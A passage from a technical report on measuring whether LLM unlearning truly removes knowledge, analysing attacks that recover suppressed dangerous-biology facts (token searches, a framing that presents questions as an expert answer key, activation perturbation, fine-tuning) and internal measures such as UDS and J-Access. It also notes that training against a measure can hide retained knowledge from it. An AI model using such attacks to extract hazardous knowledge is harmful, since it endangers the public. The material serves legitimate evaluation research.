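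Factor analysis and PCA can also disagree about the number of dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One way to choose the number of dimensions is to keep those that explain more variance than the corresponding dimensions of random data. This test gave three dimensions with factor analysis and two with PCA.

A factor model also predicts the correlations between measures, so the data can contradict it, whereas PCA only rearranges the data and can't be tested this way. In the same study, a single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance but fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. RMSEA measures the gap between the correlations a factor model predicts and those observed, and researchers usually want it no higher than about 0.10. Three factors fitted much better, and one of them, how strictly a language model refuses,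 was almost unrelated to another (a correlation of 0.01).

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn dangerous biology. They saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) for each method and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65 models.

Two of the eight methods, gradient difference and RMU, are familiar. RMU+LAT combines RMU with training against attacks on the model's activations. RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, and RR (representation rerouting) pushes them towards a direction at right angles to their original one. ELM trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. TAR trains against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes the model, and PB&J filters out the activation directions that matter most for the forget set.

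Five of the attacks change only the input. Two search for effective strings of tokens using the model's gradients, which show how each change would affect the model's output. A third searches for likely-looking text, and a fourth has a language model propose additions and revise them based on the target model's accuracy. The fifth is a handwritten introduction that presents the questions as an answer key verified by experts.

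The other six attacks tamper with the model. Two add a disturbance to its activations, either where text enters the model or at its fifth layer. A third, pruning, deletes the least important 15 per cent of its weights. The remaining three fine-tune the model. One trains it on Wikipedia text ("benign" fine-tuning), and two train it on biology papers, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Every attack except fine-tuning and pruning had to use the same text or disturbance for every question, so that it could not force the right answer to each one.

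The table shows the best checkpoint for each method, with percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25.

| Method | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
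| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

The unlearning score rewards lost accuracy on WMDP and penalises lost usefulness:

S = [(a₀ − a) − (u₀ − u)] / (a₀ − 0.25),

where a and u are accuracy and usefulness after unlearning, and a₀ and u₀ are the original model's values. RR lost 0.44 in accuracy and 0.01 in usefulness, so its score is 0.43/0.45, or 0.96. TAR and GradDiff scored badly because their models often could not write fluently.

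Fine-tuning was by far the most effective attack. A single weight update on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text is unlikely to have taught a model that much dangerous biology, so most of that knowledge had probably survived unlearning.

Che and colleagues ran the PCA on a table of the gains in accuracy that attacks produced, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They subtracted each column's average and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, to give better-unlearned models more weight. Three components explained 89 per cent of the variation. The first mainly separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks.

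The correlations between attacks show a similar division. Results for the input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while results for the tampering attacks correlated more weakly, both with one another and with the input attacks. Pruning and benign fine-tuning grouped with the input attacks that don't use gradients. The two kinds of biology fine-tuning differed considerably, so even "relearning" may not be a single kind of test.

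*aiXamine* (2026), which tests models through their outputs alone, found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories within a test of jailbreak resistance. It concluded that resisting one style of jailbreak gives almost no guarantee of resisting another. Such a gap in level is compatible with the high correlations between input attacks. If every model scored 47 points lower on role-play than on coded requests, the two styles would still rank the models identically.

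### Fine-tuning as an upper limit on prompts

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what someone with only prompts might recover. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of attack measure the same property. If fine-tuning restored every model to 75 per cent, it would match or beat every prompt in the table, but an evaluator couldn't use those identical scores to tell which models resist prompts best.

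The result was weaker when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supplied a new attack. Some of the researchers worked at the Institute, but the colleagues who developed the defences had no access to the attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations between tampering and the new attack were also lower than before, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted it to some extent.

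The predictions were also weaker when the questions changed. Scores on the institute's own test of dangerous biology correlated 0.64 with accuracy on WMDP. Gains under tampering only weakly predicted the part of each score that WMDP accuracy could not predict, again except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that tampering attacks can be informative about other attacks without being informative about other tasks, which fits the disagreement between TOFU and WMDP in the study by Rybak and colleagues.

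In another test, they predicted how well the strongest input attack would succeed on models from a method left out of the analysis. With four predictors, including tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. It did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack's success, so tampering results seem to provide some information about the worst case that other prompts don't.

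### From "low-dimensional" to "one construct"

Che and colleagues do not claim that robustness is one construct. They suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, and also that tampering works through different mechanisms from prompts. Someone who wanted to use their result to defend a single construct would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Three components explain 89 per cent of the variation in gains under attack.
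2. So a few properties of the models determine how well they resist every attack.
3. The main one of these properties is robustness.
4. So robustness is one construct, and a test using any of the attacks measures it.

The 89 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because the published procedure centres the gains but does not put them on a common scale, so PCA gives more influence to attacks whose results vary more. Among the eight models in the table, the variance of the gain from the best tampering attack is about six times that of the best input attack. If all 11 attacks were uncorrelated and two had six times the variance of each of the other nine, three components would still explain (6 + 6 + 1)/(12 + 9), or 62 per cent, of the variation. The high correlations between input attacks show that the real attacks do share something, but some of the 89 per cent may come only from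 the scale of the fine-tuning results. Their large variance could also partly explain why the first component separates them from the rest.

Even if three properties do explain the results, that would not make robustness a single construct. Ten thermometers and ten barometers in the same garden would produce 20 columns of readings that two dimensions could summarise almost perfectly, but temperature and pressure are different things. A developer whose models differed along three dimensions could rank them differently on each one. The same team's experiment on jailbreaks comes closer to the pattern expected from a common cause, because every attack had a positive weight in the first component. But it used only nine models and found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks.

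A component is also not a cause. Suppose one score depends only on how much knowledge a model retains and another only on how reluctant it is to answer. If the two scores correlate at 0.6 across models, the first component is their sum and accounts for (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80 per cent, of the variance. The second is their difference. Neither component is one of the two causes, and the large first component hides the fact that there are two. Similarly, the three components in the attack data could be replaced by any rotation of them, which would account for the same 89 per cent of the variance.

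Neither PCA of existing models nor the common-factor model can meet the causal standard of Borsboom and colleagues. Kearns has the same reservation about the factors in benchmark scores, and suggests intervening on the circuits inside a model instead.

### A gain depends on the starting score

A further problem is that the PCA analysed the gain from each attack, which is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before. A model can have a small gain because it resists the attack or because it had nothing to regain. The original model in the table gained only 1 point under the best tampering attack, less than any of the unlearned models. By this measure it would be the most robust model, though it never went through unlearning.

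Weighting by the unlearning score removes this extreme case, because the original model's weight is zero. But a half-trained checkpoint still counts, and its gain may be small because it still answers most questions correctly. The weighting also discounts TAR, the only method that resisted fine-tuning well. Even TAR's best checkpoint had less than a tenth of the weight of RR's. It is reasonable to discount a model that can't write properly, but the resulting dimensions mostly describe models that fail against fine-tuning.

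Gains under different attacks can also correlate because they share a starting score. The gains from two attacks are A₁ − B and A₂ − B, where B is accuracy before any attack and A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies after each attack. If A₁, A₂ and B are unrelated and equally variable, the gains still correlate at 0.5, because a model with an unusually low B tends to have an unusually large gain on both. In real data, B is probably related to A₁ and A₂, which would make this effect smaller or larger, so its size in the 65 models is unknown. Repeating the analysis with accuracy after attack instead of gains, or with B held constant, would show how much the shared starting score affects the results.

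### Sixty-five checkpoints or eight methods

Eight checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because each continues the training of the one before with the same data and settings. Che and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that they use their p-values only for geometric intuition, not as formal tests. When they tested predictions, they rightly held out all the models from one method at a time.

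A rough correction uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between methods rather than between checkpoints of the same method. With m checkpoints per method and an intraclass correlation ρ, n models carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.7, the 65 models would count as 65/5.9, or about 11. (The formula strictly applies to averages, so for correlations it is only a guide, and 0.7 is an assumption.) With 65 independent cases, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.42 to 0.74. With 11 cases the interval runs from about 0 to 0.88.

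If ρ is low, the effective sample size is larger, but most of the variation is between early and late checkpoints of the same method. The correlations would then mainly reflect longer training changing several results together. Developers choosing an unlearning method instead need to know whether a method that does better than others against prompts also does better against tampering.

The table of best checkpoints gives some evidence on whether methods that resist input attacks also resist tampering. Across its eight methods, accuracy after the best input attack and accuracy after the best tampering attack have a rank correlation of −0.16, calculated for this report from the published figures. GradDiff had the lowest accuracy after input attacks, meaning it resisted them best, but the second highest after tampering. RMU was among the three methods least resistant to input attacks but was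 second only to TAR in resisting tampering.

The rank correlation also depends on the choice of score. It is 0.31 with gains instead of final accuracies. Without GradDiff and TAR, the two methods that damaged fluency, it is −0.23 for final accuracies and 0.06 for gains. With eight methods, the interval for −0.16 runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so none of these values differs reliably from zero or from a fairly strong correlation. The two kinds of resistance may still be related, but these results do not support using one to rank methods on the other.

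Results can agree across checkpoints even when they don't agree across methods. Each cell in the invented example below gives the percentage-point gain under prompts, then under fine-tuning.

| Method | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 6, 25 | 12, 38 |
| B | 1, 12 | 5, 28 | 10, 42 |
| C | 1, 14 | 4, 31 | 8, 46 |

Across all nine checkpoints, the two gains correlate at 0.89 because both grow as training suppresses more of the knowledge. Among the late checkpoints, however, the two rankings are exactly opposite, with C resisting prompts best and fine-tuning worst. A PCA of the nine rows would find one dominant component, but using it to choose a method for a model with public weights would lead a developer to a poor choice.

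Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, so anyone with enough computing power could separate the correlation within methods from the correlation between methods. They would calculate the first after subtracting each method's average from its checkpoints' results, and the second from the averages themselves.

### Is the common factor just the strength of unlearning?

Kearns studied a similar problem using 4,395 language models and 19 reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. The number of parameters in a model predicted about 47 per cent of the differences in this factor, although it looked like general ability.

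Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes model size explicitly. Each factor depends on the logarithm of the parameter count plus a remainder, and each task score depends on the factors plus its own error. Task scores also rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With these changes, Kearns found three substantial factors instead of one dominant factor. They explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was "illusory".

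The published comparisons only partly support this. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the variance, almost the same as with size included. The curve alone was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the raw scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tasks had a good deal in common besides size.

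Both explanations could apply to unlearning. Accuracy on WMDP cannot fall much below 25 per cent, so equal gains may mean different things at different starting points. On the scale that Kearns uses, which is

log[(a − c)/(1 − a)]

for accuracy a and guessing rate c, a rise from 26 to 36 per cent is more than four times as large as a rise from 50 to 60. Three components on one scale could become two or four on another. The formula also breaks down for models at or below the guessing rate, such as GradDiff at 25 per cent and ELM at 24, so an analyst would need a version that tolerates them.

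Among unlearned models, the strength of the unlearning training could play the part of size, and its possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the gains under two attacks each correlate 0.8 with strength. Strength alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. If the observed correlation is 0.78, the lowest between any two input attacks, what remains with strength held constant is

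(0.78 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.39.

The same calculation lowers the highest observed correlation from 0.97 to 0.92. Strength could therefore explain much of the agreement between some pairs of attacks but hardly any between the most similar pairs. The 0.8 is invented, but a researcher could estimate the real figure from the released checkpoints.

Strength is not always a nuisance variable. If longer training deletes more knowledge, robustness should rise with it, and holding strength constant would discard some of the property that the tests are supposed to measure. The same is true of size, since larger models are usually more capable. If unlearning deletes knowledge, accuracy after fine-tuning should fall from one checkpoint to the next, whereas if it only suppresses knowledge, that accuracy should stay near its original level while accuracy on plain questions falls. Apart from TAR, the best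 checkpoints all returned to between 57 and 71 per cent accuracy after tampering, compared with 71 for the original model. That looks much more like suppression, so the main dimension among these models may be how strongly training has hidden the knowledge.

### Why a fuller model would be hard to fit

An obvious next step is a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the factors in advance and tests whether they fit. For a multitrait-multimethod matrix, each score then has two sources besides its unique part:

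x = λT + γM + u,

where T is a trait, M is a factor for the method of testing, and λ and γ are their loadings. In principle, this would separate stored knowledge from the effects of, say, testing by fine-tuning. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, points out that the equation treats traits and methods identically, and that a "method factor" is really a property of whoever takes the test. In unlearning, the factor for fine-tuning might be how quickly a model learns anything at all, which a developer would want to know about.

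The model has often failed to give usable estimates in psychology. Brannick and Spector (1990), in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, fitted it to 18 published matrices, and 17 gave impossible results such as negative variances or correlations above 1. The estimation did not converge for 12 of them. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, obtained a proper solution for only 24 per cent of 255 real matrices and 22 per cent of 180 simulated ones.

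Counting equations suggests that there should be no problem. Three traits and three methods give nine scores and 36 correlations, and the model has to estimate only 18 loadings and six correlations between factors. But the equations may not contain enough separate information. Suppose that all the traits behave alike and all the methods do too. Let φ be the correlation between traits and ψ the correlation between methods. Then every correlation in the matrix is one of three kinds:

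- same trait, different method: λ² + γ²ψ
- different trait, same method: λ²φ + γ²
- different trait and method: λ²φ + γ²ψ

There are four unknowns and only three distinct equations. If the observed values are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, at least two very different answers fit perfectly:

| | Variance due to trait (λ²) | Variance due to method (γ²) | Correlation between traits (φ) | Correlation between methods (ψ) |
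|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two answers differ on whether the trait or the method matters more, and no amount of data could show which is right. Statisticians call such a model unidentified. Real loadings are never exactly equal, but when they are nearly equal, different answers fit almost equally well, and small errors in the data can determine which one the program returns. Brannick and Spector also found some sets of unequal loadings that the program could not recover, and a case in which it ran without warning and returned the wrong values.

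Small samples and a single score for each combination of trait and method make failure more likely. *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* found that standard estimation converged only 54.5 per cent of the time, even for a simpler confirmatory model with 30 cases and a true correlation of 0.30. A set of 65 checkpoints that counts as about 11 independent models would make convergence less likely still. Very high correlations also cause problems. *Adaptation and validation of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI) in Polish* compared Polish and English versions of a questionnaire, treating language as the method. Factors for the two languages correlated between 0.94 and 0.99, which made one model numerically unstable, and the full model with trait and method factors gave no proper solution. Two input attacks that correlate at 0.97 could easily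 cause the same problems.

One alternative is to drop the method factors and let the unique parts of scores from the same method correlate. Marsh and Bailey obtained proper solutions for 99 per cent of the real matrices this way. This approach assumes that different methods have nothing in common apart from the traits, which is doubtful for repeated sampling and adaptive prompts because both depend on what the model writes and often on the same judge.

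Another alternative depends on the kind of methods the tester uses. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, such as randomly chosen students who rate the same professor, from structurally different ones, such as a person's own report and a parent's. Paraphrases of a question or random seeds for an attack are interchangeable, while plain questions, repeated sampling, adaptive prompts and relearning are structurally different. In simulations with structurally different methods, giving every method its own factor more often produced a method factor that explained almost nothing, and the usual measures of fit often failed to show that the model was wrong.

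For such methods, Geiser and colleagues recommend choosing one as the reference and giving factors only to the others. If relearning were the reference, the trait would be removal as measured by relearning, and the factor for adaptive prompts would capture whatever makes a model do better or worse against those prompts than its relearning results predict. This approach is easier to estimate, but the meaning of the trait depends on the reference, so an analyst who chose adaptive prompts instead would estimate a different trait from the same data.

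## Measures of what remains inside the model

Factor analysis can show that several scores vary together, but it cannot identify the cause. If the four measures of robustness share one cause, the natural candidate is the knowledge still stored in the model. Several research groups have tried to measure that knowledge directly by examining a model's activations instead of its answers.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

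A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its activations up to the next. In activation patching, a researcher copies the activations at one layer from one model into another and lets the second model finish the computation. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, built the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) on this technique. It needs three models: the full model, which learned the forget set, the retain model, and the unlearned model. For Moshe Ben-David's birthplace, the procedure is as follows:

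1. Give the full model the sentence "Moshe Ben-David was born in Tel Aviv" and record the log-probability it assigns to "Tel Aviv".
2. Run the retain model on the same sentence. Copy its activations at one layer into the full model, at the positions where the model predicts the birthplace, and record how far the log-probability falls. Call this fall Δ₁. Repeat for every layer, and keep the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05. These are the layers that hold the knowledge.
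3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations, and call the fall Δ₂.
4. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁ at each of those layers, cut the ratio off at 0 and 1, and average the ratios with Δ₁ as the weight.

If the unlearned model's activations hurt the prediction as much as the retain model's do, they no longer carry the fact. If they don't hurt it at all, the fact is still there. Suppose that only two layers hold the birthplace:

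| Layer | Δ₁ (retain model) | Δ₂ (unlearned model) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

The score is (0.4 × 0.25 + 1.6 × 0.75)/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.65, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is erased to the retain model's level. If Δ₂ at layer 14 were 2.4, the ratio would be 1.5, but the cut-off would reduce it to 1. UDS therefore scores over-forgetting the same as a perfect match with the retain model.

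A simpler technique, the logit lens, applies the full model's final output step directly to the activations of a middle layer. Its scores can differ sharply from those of UDS. For one TOFU answer, "historical fiction", in a model unlearned with IdkDPO, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80 and UDS gave 0.21. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the activations so that the output step alone could not convert them into the answer, but the full model's later layers still could.

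UDS therefore measures what the *full* model can do with the unlearned model's activations, which may be more than the unlearned model can do with them. UDS can also miss knowledge that remains in the weights. If the imagined password model's activations carry Ben-David's birthplace only when the password appears, UDS would count the fact as erased even though the weights still store it.

### Validation on models with known contents

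Lee, Kim and Jo ran part of the experiment that Borsboom and colleagues' causal standard requires. They varied how much of the forget set a model had learned and checked whether UDS changed accordingly. For 1-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the forget set, UDS was 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. The last value is 1 by construction, because that model is the retain model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results. None of these models had learned to hide what they knew, so the harder half of the experiment remains to be done.

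They also repeated Dorna and colleagues' tests of faithfulness and robustness, this time with 20 scores and 150 unlearned models. UDS came first on both tests, with 0.971 for faithfulness and 0.932 for robustness. The faithfulness result means that UDS put about 26 of the 900 pairs of models in the wrong order.

They changed the stability formula, because the original penalised a score only for rising after quantization or relearning. If quantization garbles a model's writing and ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the original formula gives full marks. The new one penalises changes in both directions. For quantization it is

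Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|),

where m and m′ are the values before and after, so the same fall gets 0.67. The formula for relearning compares the unlearned model's change with the retain model's in the same way. Several scores changed places:

| Score | Overall, original study | Overall, new study |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE against a paraphrase | 0.72 | 0.21 |
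| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| LOSS | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Across the 12 scores in both studies, the rank correlation between the old and new results is only 0.43. The change of formula cannot fully explain this difference. Where a score rises too much, the original formula gives some ratio r and the new one gives 2r/(1 + r), which is never lower. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute ROUGE's poor stability under relearning to such excessive rises, so the new formula should have raised its stability, but it fell from 0.48 to 0.20. For LOSS, the new formula alone could have raised stability under quantization from 0.48 to at most 0.65, but it reached 0.94. The new study used 150 unlearned models and the original about 400, so much of the change in ranking probably comes from the choice of models.

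UDS also correlates only weakly with resistance to membership inference, which should be closely related to it. Across the best versions of eight unlearning methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.24. UNDIAL had the deepest erasure (0.87) but almost the worst resistance score (0.09). Depth also varies within a single model. In one IdkNLL model, UDS was 0.62 for answers to yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other kind of answer, including names and titles.

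A practical drawback of UDS is that it requires a retain model. Skipping step 2 and averaging Δ₂ over all layers gives almost the same ranking of the 150 models (rank correlation 0.994), but the result no longer has a fixed scale. All of this validation used TOFU.

### Does the amount inside predict relearning?

If stored knowledge drives relearning, a measure taken before retraining should predict what the model relearns. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measure, Don't Optimize* with a different internal measure, J-Access, which covers only questions where the model does not give the answer. For each question, J-Access estimates which words the middle- and late-layer activations would lead to and checks whether the hidden name is among the top ten. The retain model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. The median across 398 unlearned TOFU models was 0.69.

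They then retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. As a control, they retrained the retain model in the same way. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70) and regained more answers beyond the retain model's gain (0.35). J-Access also agreed with UDS, although the two work quite differently. Their correlation was negative (−0.72) because J-Access measures access and UDS measures erasure.

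UDS itself separated models that relearned from models that did not:

| Model | UDS | Answers regained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, deep | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.34 | 80.0 |
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 69.5 |

This is the best evidence so far that something inside the model underlies at least one of the four measures. It is less clear that the stock of remaining facts is the cause. J-Access could not predict *which* facts would return, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.56. If each fact returned because its own trace had survived, the facts with the strongest traces should have returned first. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning instead blocks a retrieval pathway that many facts share, and that retraining on a few facts reopens it for all of them. The common cause would then be how firmly the pathway is blocked. J-Access was also a much weaker predictor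 of regained answers among models that already passed the usual test of forgetting, where the correlation was 0.18.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found an apparently opposite relationship. Across 11 models, those whose internal structure had changed more on the forgotten topic regained more accuracy after retraining (0.65). However, the sample included models that unlearning had barely affected, which had nothing to regain, and collapsed models, which regained little because they could no longer do much. As in the study of eleven attacks, a gain depends partly on the starting score.

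### Activation fragmentation

Peleg and colleagues use a method that needs neither a retain model nor the original model. They give a model a question and answer about Harry Potter, then the same text with invented names, so that Harry becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of the effect of the wording and leaves the effect of the real names. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The paper calls this scatter fragmentation.

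One version of the measure divides the questions into ten groups, finds each group's average direction, and takes the mean squared distance between those directions. This distance equals 2 − 2c, where c is the average cosine between the directions. It is 0 when all the directions are the same and 2 when they are at right angles to each other.

In all ten models that Peleg and colleagues tested, the directions were more scattered for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter. This does not prove that the measure detects knowledge, because the TOFU questions concern many unrelated authors while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. The TOFU directions might therefore scatter even in a model that knew every author. A fairer test would compare a model trained on TOFU with a retain model on the same questions.

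To test whether fragmentation predicts recovery, they ran four attacks on the unlearned models from their crossed design, which covered Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. They published results for 44 runs, one per unlearned model. The first attack put five worked examples before the question, the second searched for an effective string of tokens to add after it, the third steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, and the fourth was membership inference. For each attack, the table gives a measure that predicted success after correction for testing nine measures at once.

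| Attack | Internal measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Scatter between group directions | −0.51 |
| Token string | Spread of the raw activations | +0.45 |
| Steering | Spread of the differences | +0.48 |
| Membership inference | None | – |

More scatter was associated with less recovery from worked examples but more recovery from the other two attacks. Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples succeed only if there is a single coherent direction to revive, while the other two attacks can exploit any of many directions. They acknowledge that they have not tested this.

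### What the change of sign shows

If one internal quantity drove all recovery, a good measure of it should correlate with attack success in the same direction for every attack. The published correlations change sign between attacks, but the opposite signs come from different measures, so they do not imply that the attacks' results conflict. Strong correlations of opposite sign for a single measure would imply that. The scatter between group directions correlated −0.51 with success for worked examples, −0.06 for token strings and 0.00 for steering, so it did not predict success for the last two attacks in either direction.

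Even for a single attack, the sign of the correlation can depend on the measure. For token strings, the correlation was +0.45 with the spread of raw activations but −0.85 with another measure of scatter, taken at layer 29 in a subset of 11 runs. CKA, an older measure used in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compares the overall geometry of two models' activations. All four attacks did better when the unlearned model more closely resembled its original by this measure, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.43. Two of the four correlations survived correction. A common cause would produce this pattern, but so could stronger unlearning, by changing the activations and lowering every attack's success.

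The outcome data are also weak, because worked examples recovered almost nothing. They made no difference in 23 of the 44 runs and never added more than two correct answers out of 25. Ten of the 15 runs with any gain were about Shakespeare, and the directions for Shakespeare were already the least scattered in all three models before unlearning. Without the Shakespeare runs, the correlation shrinks from −0.51 to about −0.22, so much of it reflects the subject rather than the unlearning.

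The token-string attack used only five questions per run and scored zero in all nine runs on the three original models, which had not undergone unlearning. Either the attack did not run properly on those models, or its success rate does not measure recoverable knowledge. A figure caption in the paper describes Llama 3 as completely resistant to this attack under every unlearning method, but the attack had success rates of 40 to 100 per cent in 11 of 15 runs.

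Those individual results can also be used to correlate the attacks with each other, without any internal measure. The rank correlations across the 44 runs are as follows.

| | Worked examples | Token string | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token string | 0.26 | | |
| Steering | −0.07 | 0.42 | |
| Membership inference | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The only sizeable figure comes mostly from gradient ascent, which resisted both steering and token strings in nearly every run. Without its nine runs, the correlation between those two attacks falls from 0.42 to 0.04, and the correlation between steering and membership inference goes from 0.01 to −0.52. (The paper's account of the membership score is contradictory about whether a high value means more forgetting, so the signs in the bottom row are uncertain.)

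These figures are little evidence of a single property behind all the attacks, but unreliable scores would produce similar figures even if there were one. A success rate of 0.8 measured on five questions has a standard error of about 0.18. Only 26 of the 44 runs met the paper's criteria for successful unlearning.

### The circularity problem

Different attacks give conflicting results, so researchers use internal measures to decide which results to trust. But a measure chosen because it predicts an attack's results cannot be an independent check on that attack.

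Suppose that model P resists attacks using token strings but not those using worked examples, and model Q does the opposite. An evaluator who chose an internal measure because it predicts the success of worked-example attacks will tend to find that Q has less knowledge left. One who chose a measure because it predicts the success of token-string attacks will tend to find that P does. Both can cite a significant correlation, but their conclusions depend on which attack they chose. This would matter little if all attacks ranked models alike, but then nobody would need the internal measure to decide between the models. Searching across many measures and layers makes the problem worse. Peleg and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis covered 4,224 combinations of layer, measure and attack, enough to find a good predictor of almost any attack by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests.

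A measure can also predict attack success but detect knowledge poorly. CKA correlated with the success of all four attacks, but when Lee, Kim and Jo used a version of it to separate models that had learned the forget set from models that had not, its AUC was only 0.65.

Peleg and colleagues recognise the danger of circularity and avoid it in their first experiment by using authors that no model could know. UDS also avoids it, because its faithfulness depends on what each model learned in training, not on any attack. Neither includes a case where knowledge is certainly present but hidden. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds one. For every input, its suppressed model has exactly the same lower-layer activations as a model that knows the facts, so the facts must still be encoded there whatever the model answers. Internal measures distinguished the models in which knowledge was present, absent or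 suppressed, but they disagreed about real unlearning methods. Real unlearning may leave models in states unlike those of all three reference models.

An experiment on a small artificial network in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) suggests one reason for such disagreement. The network retained a usable signal below the threshold at which it would affect the output, and restoring a single parameter partly exposed it. The same repair did not work in another network, whose internal representation could adapt during training. What an attack recovers can therefore depend on which parameters it is allowed to change as well as on how much information remains. Attacks could rank models differently even if their results had a common cause.

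A measure that passes every test on existing models may fail once developers train against it. Song and colleagues added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning objective. At the strongest setting, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned after retraining rose from 28 to 39 per cent, and UDS barely changed (0.75 to 0.76). The training had hidden the knowledge from J-Access. Choosing among finished models by an internal score also optimises for that score, though less strongly. Lee, Kim and Jo recommend using UDS this way to select training settings, but they did not test whether it remains accurate when developers optimise for it.

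## Designing a valid evaluation suite

No published score is reliable enough to replace all the others, so an evaluator needs several tests. The decision the tests are meant to support determines which ones to run and how good the results have to be.

### Start from the decision

A developer who has removed knowledge from a model may want to offer the model through a chat interface, publish its weights, or prove to someone that their data are gone. Each of these goals requires a different definition of "removed".

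| Decision | Sense of "removed" | Access levels to test | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release behind an interface | Users cannot reach the knowledge | Outputs, plus any fine-tuning service on offer | A model without the knowledge, under the same attacks |
| Release of weights | The model no longer stores the knowledge | Outputs, activations and weights | A model without the knowledge, after the same further training |
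| Proof of deletion | The model is indistinguishable from a retain model | Whatever an auditor or attacker could realistically use | Several retain models, with differences in either direction counting against the developer |

Suppression may be enough when users can reach the model only through an interface, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al.) calls suppression methods "necessarily imperfect". The company therefore needs a budget curve showing how much suppressed knowledge leaks after 1, 100 or 10,000 attempts, to compare with the limits it places on users.

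Once the weights are public, the developer should assume that someone will retrain the model. A reasonable standard is that the unlearned model should relearn the dangerous facts no faster than a model that never had them. A stricter standard would require making the facts harder to learn than they were originally.

In an opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) advised the EU's national regulators to treat a model as anonymous only if they have enough evidence that nobody could extract personal data about people in the training data by reasonable means, and that the model's answers do not relate to those people. The opinion is about anonymity rather than deletion requests, but a developer who claims to have deleted someone's data could well face similar questions. What counts as "reasonable means" presumably depends on access, since fine-tuning is an obvious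 thing to try on a model that anyone can download.

The retain model also has to suit the decision. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept. Deleting a person's records is untraining, so the right reference is a model trained without those records. The quantity to remove is the difference

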